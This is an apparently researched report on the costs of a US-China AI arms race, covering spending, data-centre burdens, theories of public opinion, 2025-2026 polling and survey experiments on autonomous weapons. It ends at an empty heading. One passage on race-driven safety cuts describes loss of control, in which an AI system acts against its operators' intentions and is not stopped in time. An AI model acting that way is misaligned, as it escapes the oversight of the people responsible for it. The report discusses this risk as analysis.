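# The costs of an AI arms race: how publics and policymakers respond, and whether crises bring mobilisation

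## What an AI arms race costs, and theories of when people accept such costs

An AI arms race is a competition between states, chiefly the United States and China, to gain or keep a lead in artificial intelligence that has military or strategic value. The phrase became common after 2015, when AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter against a race to build autonomous weapons. In 2017 China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and in 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race".

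An AI arms race uses money and electricity, reduces trade, and may make people less safe and war more likely. Citizens bear much of this burden as taxpayers, bill payers, investors or potential victims. How much they will tolerate depends partly on events. An attack or a rival's technical feat can be a crisis trigger, a sudden event after which governments adopt or seriously consider a policy that was politically infeasible before. Sometimes mobilisation follows, meaning a large, fast shift of public money, people, industry or legal powers to a national goal. Psychologists and political scientists have several theories that help explain when this happens, not all of which agree.

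### A disputed term

The political scientist Michael Wallace strictly defined an arms race in 1979 as two or more rivals of roughly comparable strength raising military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. He treated real growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year as normal and growth above 10 per cent as a sign of an arms race. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied this test and found that AI did not meet it. One estimate put American military research and development on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Scharre added that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 per cent and described the rivalry as an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever military organisation learns to use the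 technology.

Spending plans have since grown a great deal. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $1.45 trillion in total, of which $102.5 billion, or about 7 per cent, comes under the heading "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the request for DAWG, a small Pentagon group that works on drones and autonomous systems, rose from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a single year. It also puts the whole request 42 per cent above the current budget. Growth of that size would easily pass Wallace's threshold.

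But Congress has not granted it. Only $1 billion of the DAWG money is in the base budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The entire $102.5 billion belongs to a $350 billion package that depends on reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. So does a $4.2 billion request for the military's own AI infrastructure, a programme that had no funding in the two previous years, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. In November 2026 Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said that Congress was out of time for reconciliation and that the total would probably be closer to $1 trillion, as Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons*. Bloomberg's percentage implies a current budget slightly above $1 trillion, so Coons's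 figure would mean hardly any growth.

Whether spending counts as "large" also depends on the measure. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes its $1.07 trillion recommendation as the biggest annual discretionary investment in defence in American history, after inflation. It also puts the sum at 3.22 per cent of national income, substantially below the Cold War average. The United States has therefore requested arms-race growth but not yet paid for it, and Wallace's definition would still require a matching surge in China.

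A looser meaning of "arms race" fits the facts better. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, accepts that neither country is spending abnormally on AI weapons but defends the term as an imperfect metaphor for states that compete across their whole economies because each fears falling behind. This competition is driven by threat perception, which is how likely and how harmful people judge a danger from another state, group or technology to be. Two critics, Justin Sherman and Jeffrey Ding, object that scientists and companies in many countries build AI together, so it is misleading to describe a race between two separate national teams. Kot replies that governments decide how much of that exchange may continue, and the chip controls support this point.

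### The costs and who bears them

Taxpayers pay for the military part of an AI arms race. If both sides spend more and the balance of power stays the same, each has given up money that could have gone to schools, hospitals or tax cuts.

Private spending is far larger. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expected to spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*. Their combined budget is about seven times the Pentagon's request for new technology and autonomy. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84 per cent more than a year before. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion for the year and Microsoft $170 billion. Shareholders and lenders bear the risk that the returns never come. Only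 part of this spending is a cost of the race, because the companies are also competing with one another for customers and would build much of this capacity even if China had no AI industry.

Data centres also need power and land. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres of all kinds used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023, and projected 6.7 to 12 per cent by 2028. Households pay more if a utility spreads the price of new plants and lines across all its customers, and neighbours live with the noise, the water use and the loss of farmland. These burdens are local, while the supposed gain, a national lead over China, goes to everyone. That invites opposition, and some advocates of the build-out respond by invoking the rivalry with China. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the head of a policy group funded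 by Meta blames Chinese propaganda for a campaign to persuade Americans to stop building data centres.

The United States and China both lose trade. The American controls of October 2022 covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them. One analyst quoted by Kot said they would send Chinese companies "back to the Stone Age", and another judged the economic damage far out of proportion to the military concerns Washington cited. American officials insisted that the controls were aimed only at China's armed forces. American chip sellers also lose a market, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has called the controls misguided. The Trump administration later allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, one of its more capable chips, to China under certain conditions.

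Losses of civil liberties are harder to measure. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta (then Facebook), told the US Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese competitors. Transformer describes similar arguments in later campaigns against state AI laws and, in OpenAI's case, against copyright limits on training data. The losses would fall on people who appear in surveillance databases and writers whose work trains the models. This evidence documents lobbying but does not measure how much privacy anyone has lost because of competition with China.

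The most serious harm from an AI arms race could come from weaker safety work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race would give developers less time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Money and staff would move from safety to speed, secrecy would stifle public debate, and the rivals would stop sharing safety research that both need. The result could be loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they fail to stop it in time. That risk extends to everyone, including people in countries that never joined the race.

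The evidence for this chain is mostly reasoning and analogy. Scharre's analogy is the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000. The pressure came from a funding deadline, so the case shows that haste damages testing but not how much haste a foreign rival adds. More direct evidence is Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view, quoted in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

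The last cost is a higher chance of war, which Rendall and colleagues think could come about in several ways. Faster military AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis and may tempt a weaker nuclear power to automate its launch orders. AI capability can't be counted the way missiles can, so two governments may each believe that they would win. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack first, and Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious flashpoint. The paper also gives good reasons for doubt. Both leading powers have nuclear weapons, policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) as science fiction, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from very advanced AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how smaller wars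 speed the spread of military AI, rates the resulting increase in the risk of great-power war as plausible but uncertain and possibly modest, which seems right.

### Whether racing or falling behind is worse

Critics of racing argue that it creates part of the danger it is meant to reduce. They rely on the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. In this dilemma, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, and those states respond. AI aggravates the problem because a model or a data centre can have both civilian and military uses. Kot argues that the closer a country's companies are to its government and army, the less its rivals can trust claims that a technology is civilian, and attributes the widening of American export controls to this loss of trust.

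Arbel and Tokson also argue that a lead in AI is hard to keep because competitors learn from the leader's advances. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before it answers, in September 2024, and kept its methods secret. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. On this account, a leader who speeds up also speeds up the follower, and only conquest would end the race. They acknowledge important exceptions. Rivals have been unable for decades to match stealth aircraft or the machines that print the most advanced chips, because these depend on factories and on skills that nobody can copy from a paper. Their argument is therefore stronger for algorithms than for hardware.

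Supporters of racing reply that coming second would be worse than any of this. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country behind China on AI "will fall behind everywhere", and Vice President JD Vance has raised the prospect of Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most careful version of the argument in 2024. He argued that a country with a healthy lead can slow down at the critical moment, use the time to work on alignment and then negotiate safety rules from a position of strength, while a country in a close race can do none of this. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan works only if China does not attack first, if Washington can then impose its terms on Beijing without intolerable losses, and if the winning government cares enough about safety to use its lead for it. They see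 little sign that the current administration meets the last condition.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a lead would last, which remains unsettled. If AI systems begin to improve themselves and the gains compound, a lead of a few months could become permanent, and the case for racing is serious. Arbel and Tokson instead expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to let rivals catch up.

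It also matters whether China is racing. In November 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as humans at most mental work. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, called the evidence behind the proposal threadbare. Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its main national strategy, does not mention AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. China's latest five-year plan includes only a cautious line about exploring paths to general AI. This evidence makes it seem less likely that China is racing to build AGI, but it can't rule that out, because a secret programme would leave the same public record.

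Statistics do not settle the matter, because advocates can choose among so many. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. *AI and Arms Races*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, puts American private investment at almost three times China's. The two figures probably cover different kinds of spending. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, which is a reason to check Wang's claim but not enough to reject it.

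### Six theories of public and political response

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how individuals choose under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the situation they are used to, and give losses more weight than gains of the same size, a tendency called loss aversion. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated the ratio at about 2.25 to 1. People also gamble to avoid a loss. In one experiment, 80 per cent of participants chose a certain gain of 3,000 over an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92 per cent chose the gamble.

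For AI, the theory's predictions depend on what people take as normal. Americans who assume that their country leads will feel a Chinese advance as a loss, and may accept risks to prevent it that they would refuse to take to extend the lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang similarly warned that fear of lagging behind could lead governments to tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control". But a higher electricity bill is also a loss, and the theory cannot predict which loss a voter will notice. It also leaves out emotion, although research after September 11 found that fear and anger have different effects.

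The rally effect is a short-lived rise in support for a country's leader after an international shock. John Mueller identified it in 1970 in a study of American presidents' approval ratings from Truman to Johnson. To count as a rally point, an event had to be international, involve the United States and particularly the president directly, and be specific, dramatic and sharply focused. It did not have to be a success, and John F. Kennedy's approval rose after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Mueller measured approval of the president, which does not show whether people would accept costs such as a tax increase.

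John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) argues that most people know little about most policies and form opinions from elite cues, the signals that politicians, officials and experts send. In Zaller's model, a person first has to receive a message, which takes some attention to politics. They then accept it unless it clashes with their existing loyalties, and answer pollsters from whatever considerations come to mind. The most attentive citizens support a position most when elites agree on it, and divide most when elites divide by party. American opinion around Pearl Harbor provides a wartime test of the idea. On AI the cues are mixed, since leaders of both parties warn about China while companies and officials disagree over chip exports and safety rules.

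The other approaches give more weight to government and organised groups. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), argued that long-neglected proposals suddenly become law during a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Advocates, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, keep their proposals ready and attach them to whatever problem arises. The window closes when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, when they fail to act, or when the people in office change. A window can also open without a disaster. For example, a US commission on AI recommended tighter export controls on chip-making equipment in 2021, people who shared its concerns took posts in the White House, and broad controls followed in October 2022.

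Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines focusing events, which are rare and abrupt, do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, affect a particular place or community, and become known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Such an event changes little by itself. Groups that already wanted reform use it to recruit and to press their case, while defenders of existing policy try to present it as a freak accident. Environmental organisations were ready to use the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 in this way, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year after a long deadlock. Birkland found much less conflict of this kind after hurricanes and earthquakes, which had no comparable body of campaigners.

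Thermostatic opinion is the pattern in which public demand for more of a policy falls as government supplies it. Christopher Wlezien set it out in 1995 with a simple formula:

R = P* − P

Here P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the actual level, and R is the demand for more, which is negative when people want less. In an invented example, a government spends $90 billion on defence and the public prefers $100 billion, so R is 10. A shock then raises P* to 130, and R rises to 40. When the government increases spending to 125, R falls to 5. A pollster who asks whether the country should spend more will now find less support than before the shock, even though the public is still just as alarmed and wants spending to be $30 billion higher than it did before. If the alarm later fades and P* falls to 110 while spending stays at 125, R becomes −15 and voters favour cuts.

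Pollsters rarely measure P* directly. They usually ask whether government spends too little, too much or about the right amount, which captures R. Wlezien therefore tested whether R moved in the opposite direction to actual spending, holding constant other influences, including Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union. It did for defence and for a group of social programmes taken together.

For a government or a public facing a sudden shock, the six theories imply the following.

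| Theory | Size of the response | Direction | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | Large if people feel they have lost a position they held | Towards risk and expense to recover it, or towards caution if their own money or safety is the loss they notice | Until the new situation feels normal |
| Rally effect | Large for a dramatic event that involves the leader directly | Towards the leader, and only indirectly towards a policy | Usually months |
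| Elite cues | Large when elites agree and citizens are paying attention | Wherever elites point, with a partisan split if they disagree | As long as the messages stay the same |
| Policy windows | Large only if a worked-out proposal exists | Towards the proposal already prepared | Brief for the window, possibly decades for the law |
| Focusing events | Grows with visible harm and with organised groups | Towards the aims of the groups that mobilise best | Attention fades, but new rules can stay |
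| Thermostatic opinion | Equal to the gap between preferred and actual policy | Towards more, then less as supply catches up | Until government closes the gap |

Several of these theories can hold at once, which makes a single poll series hard to interpret. If support for more defence spending falls a year after an attack, the public may have calmed down, party leaders may have started to quarrel, or the government may have spent enough. Telling these explanations apart requires data on threat perception, elite statements and actual budgets. AI adds a difficulty for the thermostatic model, because citizens have to notice P before they can react to it. Most AI spending is private, and voters who have never seen a national figure may judge the level of spending by their power bill or a nearby building site.

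## What Americans say about paying for the AI race, 2025–2026

Most Americans say it is important for their country to lead in AI, and most also say the technology is developing too fast. People can give both answers because pollsters usually ask about leadership without mentioning its drawbacks. Support for racing is much weaker when pollsters ask people to weigh it against safety, and weaker still when it would mean a data centre nearby.

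### Support for American leadership

In spring 2025 the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI development and use, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent gave a score of 6 or more and 37 per cent gave a 10. Seventy-two per cent also gave a score of 6 or more for their worry about a Chinese lead.

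RAND concluded that the public appears to see winning the race as a top national priority. That goes further than its survey question supports, because respondents could give a 10 without giving up anything or ranking AI against jobs, health care or lower taxes. RAND also found that people who knew more about AI applications thought American leadership was more important but were no more worried about China. It inferred that the worry comes from general views of China and has little to do with AI.

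Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults a similar question from 22 to 28 June 2026. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 per cent considered it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 per cent considered it somewhat important, and 22 per cent considered it not too or not at all important.

RAND's 72 per cent and Pew's 43 per cent, recorded a little over a year apart, can't show a trend because the surveys measured support differently. RAND used an eleven-point scale and counted the top five points, 6 to 10. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) lists five verbal answers, and the 43 per cent covers only the top two. Someone who told Pew "somewhat important" might well have given RAND a 6 or a 7. Counting those people as supporters would raise Pew's figure to 77 per cent, above RAND's 72.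 If only RAND's 9s and 10s count, its figure drops to about 44 per cent, almost the same as Pew's. RAND also asked about the use of AI, not just its development, and the two organisations drew on different panels. Measuring a trend would require asking comparable samples the same question at two different times.

Pew also asked which country was more advanced in developing AI. China was chosen by 36 per cent and the United States by only 12 per cent, while 18 per cent thought them about equal and 33 per cent were not sure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put China ahead (43 against 30 per cent) but much less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (34 against 54 per cent). This does not fit a simple account of loss aversion, which would suggest that people who think the lead has gone are the keenest to win it back. Cues from political leaders may explain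 more, since President Trump has made dominance in AI a national goal. The difference by age was even larger than by party, with 56 per cent of people over 64 calling American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30. Perhaps many younger Americans never felt that they had a lead in AI to lose.

### Too fast, but how much slower?

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 per cent too slowly. Most Democrats (76 per cent) and most Republicans (54 per cent) thought it was developing too quickly.

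The same poll comes closer than RAND's to a ranking of goals. *64% of Americans say AI is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many thought the same about protecting workers. About half gave promoting innovation that much importance, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China. Respondents could call every goal important, so the poll does not show what they would sacrifice.

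Most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly before the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In February, 63 per cent said so, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In May, an Economist/YouGov poll put the figure at 71 per cent, as Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports. These polls also differed in wording, so the similar results for February and September do not prove that the breach had no effect.

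Support for halting AI development depends heavily on what other options a poll offers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. In a Politico survey of more than 2,000 adults the same month, reported in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), a larger share, 48 per cent, agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause in development. Fifty-eight per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 agreed, as did 44 per cent of Trump voters. Another 28 per cent of Harris voters and 40 per cent of Trump voters preferred to keep building powerful AI for its benefits.

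The highest figure comes from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Just under two-thirds of its respondents supported an immediate pause until developers prove that the technology is safe. Few people will object to proof of safety when the question doesn't mention the drawbacks of a pause. Quinnipiac's 30 per cent is probably the best estimate of firm support for stopping, because its respondents could choose a milder option instead.

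### When the question mentions China

Trump argues that a slowdown would give China an advantage, and several pollsters have put versions of that argument to the public. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News survey of registered voters from December 2025. The Napolitan News Service (2026), which publishes the pollster Scott Rasmussen's surveys, questioned 1,000 registered voters on 9 and 10 March 2026. The polling firm Change Research questioned 2,702 from 3 to 7 April (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarised a question on falling behind from Politico's September poll. The table compares these with Quinnipiac's question on safety standards, which presented slower development as the trade-off and did not mention China.

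| Poll | What respondents weighed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if development slows | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% for care, 20% for speed |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
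| Napolitan, March 2026 | Whether lightly regulated companies are a bigger risk than strict rules that might let countries like China lead | 43% say light regulation, 33% strict rules, 23% not sure |
| Politico, September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, in order to reduce the risk from AI | Respondents "split" |

Naming China does not produce a majority for speed in any of these polls, but it seems to make the public less certain. Fox's respondents could favour care and still believe that the United States would stay ahead, because only the fast option mentioned China. Politico's question presented falling behind as a possible result of slowing down, and respondents were divided, even though 63 per cent of them saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Change Research found a majority for caution despite a similar warning, perhaps because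 "stricter rules" sounds less drastic than slowing down. The polls' samples and formats differ too much to isolate the effect of the word "China", which would take a survey experiment.

Party differences also vary between polls. Politico found Trump voters particularly keen to keep a lead over other countries. In the Napolitan News Service survey, however, slightly more Republicans (48 per cent) than Democrats (42 per cent) chose light regulation as the bigger risk. Change Research found Republicans more hostile to regulation than other voters, though more of them still wanted it than opposed it. Zaller's theory would predict this sort of inconsistency when elites send mixed cues.

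Voters see maintaining America's lead in AI and regulating it as compatible goals. When Change Research polled 2,299 registered voters in March 2025, majorities wanted to maintain that lead and to slow China's AI development. A majority also preferred stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that voters in a June 2026 survey by an advocacy group for AI regulation chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative offered. The group has an interest in that result, but pollsters with no such interest have found much the same preference.

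Few people rank the issue highly, though. In a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI came last of 13 issues (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). An organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician who favours AI regulation, commissioned the poll and had no reason to want such a low ranking. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found that 16 per cent of Americans named AI as a policy priority, more than double the share in December 2025 but far below the share who named the cost of living. Neither party has much to gain from the issue either. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither. A senator can therefore ignore a large majority for slower AI at little political risk, while a county commissioner who approves a data centre faces more.

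### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count. Opponents of the industry won nearly all of them, Political Wire reported that month in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents there and elsewhere complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

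Measures usually reach the ballot in places where a project has already caused a dispute, so these results overstate opposition in a typical town. National polls suggest that most people in a typical town would still be opposed. In March 2026 Quinnipiac found that 65 per cent of 1,397 adults opposed an AI data centre in their community. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* lists electricity costs, cited by 72 per cent, and water use, cited by 64 per cent, among the reasons. Noise was another common complaint.

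Unlike RAND and Pew, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked the same question twice. Its *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that in February and March 2026, 49 per cent of 1,330 adults opposed new data centres in their area and 21 per cent were in favour. In June and July, 61 per cent of 1,320 adults were opposed and 14 per cent in favour. All of the growth was in strong opposition, which rose from 31 to 44 per cent. Expectations of how AI would affect the country, and views on regulating it, hardly moved over the same months, so the change in opinion was specific to data centres.

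Opposition also came from voters in both parties. In the first survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57 per cent of Democrats opposed a local data centre. More Republicans opposed one (38 per cent) than supported one (28 per cent), even though Republican voters care most about leading in AI.

### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation for such results in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a data centre costs 10,000 nearby households $500 a year each in higher bills, noise and lost property value, but its contribution to a national lead in AI is worth $1 a year to each of 130 million American households. The local losses total $5 million, so the country gains $125 million a year overall. But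 the households losing $500 have far more reason to attend a council meeting than those gaining $1. Nearly all the people who would gain also live elsewhere, so they cannot vote in a local referendum.

The real benefit is also less certain than the hypothetical dollar. Residents can see a substation or a water main, but no one can tell them how much one more data center would help keep the United States ahead of China.

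On the other side, technology companies and their investors do organise, because their gains are large and concentrated. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates in the midterms and lobbying for light regulation. This money can help in Congress, since AI is a minor issue for most voters, but it is less useful in a township where people already see the costs in their power bills.

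Private financing keeps most of the cost out of public view. If Congress had raised the four biggest builders' $720 billion of spending for 2026 through taxes, the bill would have been about $5,400 per household, and the AI race would probably have been the main issue of the midterms. Instead, the companies paid from profits and borrowing. Taxpayers and electricity customers still pay part of the cost indirectly. Many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and Virginia's legislative auditors put the value of that state's exemption at $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern states, holds capacity auctions to make sure that enough power plants will be available. Its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of the auction for 2025–26 to data centres, and customers who live hundreds of miles from any data centre help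 pay it.

### What politicians did about it

State governments mostly tried to move the cost back to the companies. In June 2025 Texas passed a law that makes very large new users contribute to the cost of connecting them and lets the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency. The next month Ohio's utility regulator told the power company AEP Ohio to charge new data centres for at least 85 per cent of the electricity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This protects other customers from paying for unneeded lines when a developer overestimates its demand. Oregon placed the largest users in a separate price class.

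Washington's priority was to build quickly, and in July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and offer federal land for them. Power prices then became an embarrassment. In January 2026 the White House and a group of governors from both parties urged the grid operator PJM to hold a special auction in which technology companies would finance new power plants through 15-year contracts. In March leading AI companies signed the administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centres need. Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, but most politicians in both parties preferred to keep building them and change who pays for the power and grid upgrades.

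Strong opposition had risen by Annenberg's second survey, more than three months after the pledge. Few households could have noticed a saving by then, so this is weak evidence that saving people money won't be enough to overcome opposition.

### Do voters reject the race, or only its local burden?

The case that voters reject the race rests on widespread discontent. Majorities want AI to develop more slowly, and clear majorities in the Fox and Change Research polls chose caution over competition with China. Opposition to data centres also extends beyond people's own neighbourhoods. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (Guskin, 2026) reports an ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which about two-thirds of Americans opposed the construction of new data centres, close to the 65 per cent who told Quinnipiac they would oppose one in their own community. If people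 objected only to the location, they should be much more willing to see data centres built elsewhere. A majority in the ABC poll also called AI bad for society, an objection that has little to do with where data centres are built.

The opposing case is that people object to data centres rather than to the AI race. None of the measures they voted on was about whether the United States should stay ahead of China, and opponents complained mainly about bills, water and air. Annenberg's figures strongly support this reading, because local opposition rose by 12 points while opinions about AI as a whole did not change. More than three-quarters of Americans also told Pew that leading in AI was at least somewhat important. The broad opposition in the ABC poll is compatible with this reading too, because a distant data centre can still raise electricity prices on a shared grid.

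The second case better explains the votes, especially their timing, but it makes the public sound more committed to the race than the polls justify. Americans like the idea of leading in AI but do not rank it highly, and they tend to choose safety when pollsters make them choose between the two. If companies paid the full cost of their power and water, opposition to data centres would probably weaken, but the majority for slower development would remain.

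How much Americans would pay for a lead in AI is still unknown. None of these polls asked whether people would accept, say, an extra $10 a month on their electricity bill to keep the United States ahead of China. Nor did any ask the question just after a Chinese breakthrough or an attack.

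## Experiments on how a rival's progress changes support for military AI

Researchers can test how people might react to a Chinese breakthrough with a survey experiment, in which they give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the information. Several experiments have found that people become more willing to build AI weapons, or to pay for a technological lead, when they read that another country is catching up. But the effects are mostly modest, and respondents give up nothing by saying they support these policies.

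### When other countries build the weapons first

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans and found 55 per cent opposed to them and 26 per cent in favour. Such figures matter to campaigners for a ban because the Martens Clause, part of the laws of war since 1899, appeals to the "public conscience" where no treaty covers a case.

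The political scientist Michael Horowitz doubted that public opposition to autonomous weapons was firm, and published two survey experiments on it in 2016. Support for American development of the weapons rose significantly among respondents who read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Respondents also became more willing to use the weapons if they read that this would protect American troops.

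Carpenter objected that all these scenarios gave people reasons to favour the weapons. In her view, researchers who want to know the public conscience should ask open questions without prompting. Horowitz, in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he had only tested whether context changes opinions and had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had left out a scenario in which the weapons performed worse than other weapons because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them by default. He also argued that no question is neutral, since someone who dislikes all weapons will reject autonomous ones for that reason alone, and that some unprompted answers may not be real opinions because few people have thought about the subject.

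Horowitz's approach is more useful for studying an arms race, since governments that want such weapons will point to their rivals. But Carpenter was right that Horowitz tested only one side of the argument. His results indicate how arguments can raise support, not how far news of a malfunction could lower it. His respondents were also a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to recruit, not a cross-section of the country, although those who read no argument opposed the weapons much as Carpenter's respondents had.

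*AI on the Battlefield?* (2025) repeated the test with 2,500 Americans, when people knew AI better and the world looked less stable. Reading that rivals were already developing lethal autonomous weapons again raised support for the weapons, and so did reading that allies were. The paper concludes that security concerns can override opposition to a taboo weapon. But allies' weapons don't threaten the United States, so it is at least as plausible that respondents thought a weapon other democracies build can't be so objectionable, or that their country shouldn't fall behind anyone. Competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI in war.

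Gallup polled Americans in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen the United States in technological competition. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39 per cent supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. Support rose to 53 per cent in a scenario where other countries were building them first.

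This 14-point gap is not a reliable estimate of a causal effect, because Gallup appears to have asked the same people both questions instead of randomly assigning each person one. People who have just said no and then hear a reason to say yes can guess what the pollster is testing and feel pressure to change their answer, so the gap combines that pressure with any real concern about rivals. About 13 per cent took neither side at first, so nearly all of the gain could have come from them rather than from opponents changing their minds.

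Most experiments on autonomous weapons have used American respondents, and many have described the targets as terrorists, which may inflate approval. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, by Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues, addresses both problems with a four-country experiment on whether support depends on the type of adversary and the risk that the weapon will misidentify its target. It measures support for using autonomous weapons, which is a harder test than support for developing them, because people may want their country to own a weapon as a deterrent and still oppose firing it. The support that Gallup measured therefore might not extend to using the weapons in a war.

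### Three arguments about a race with China

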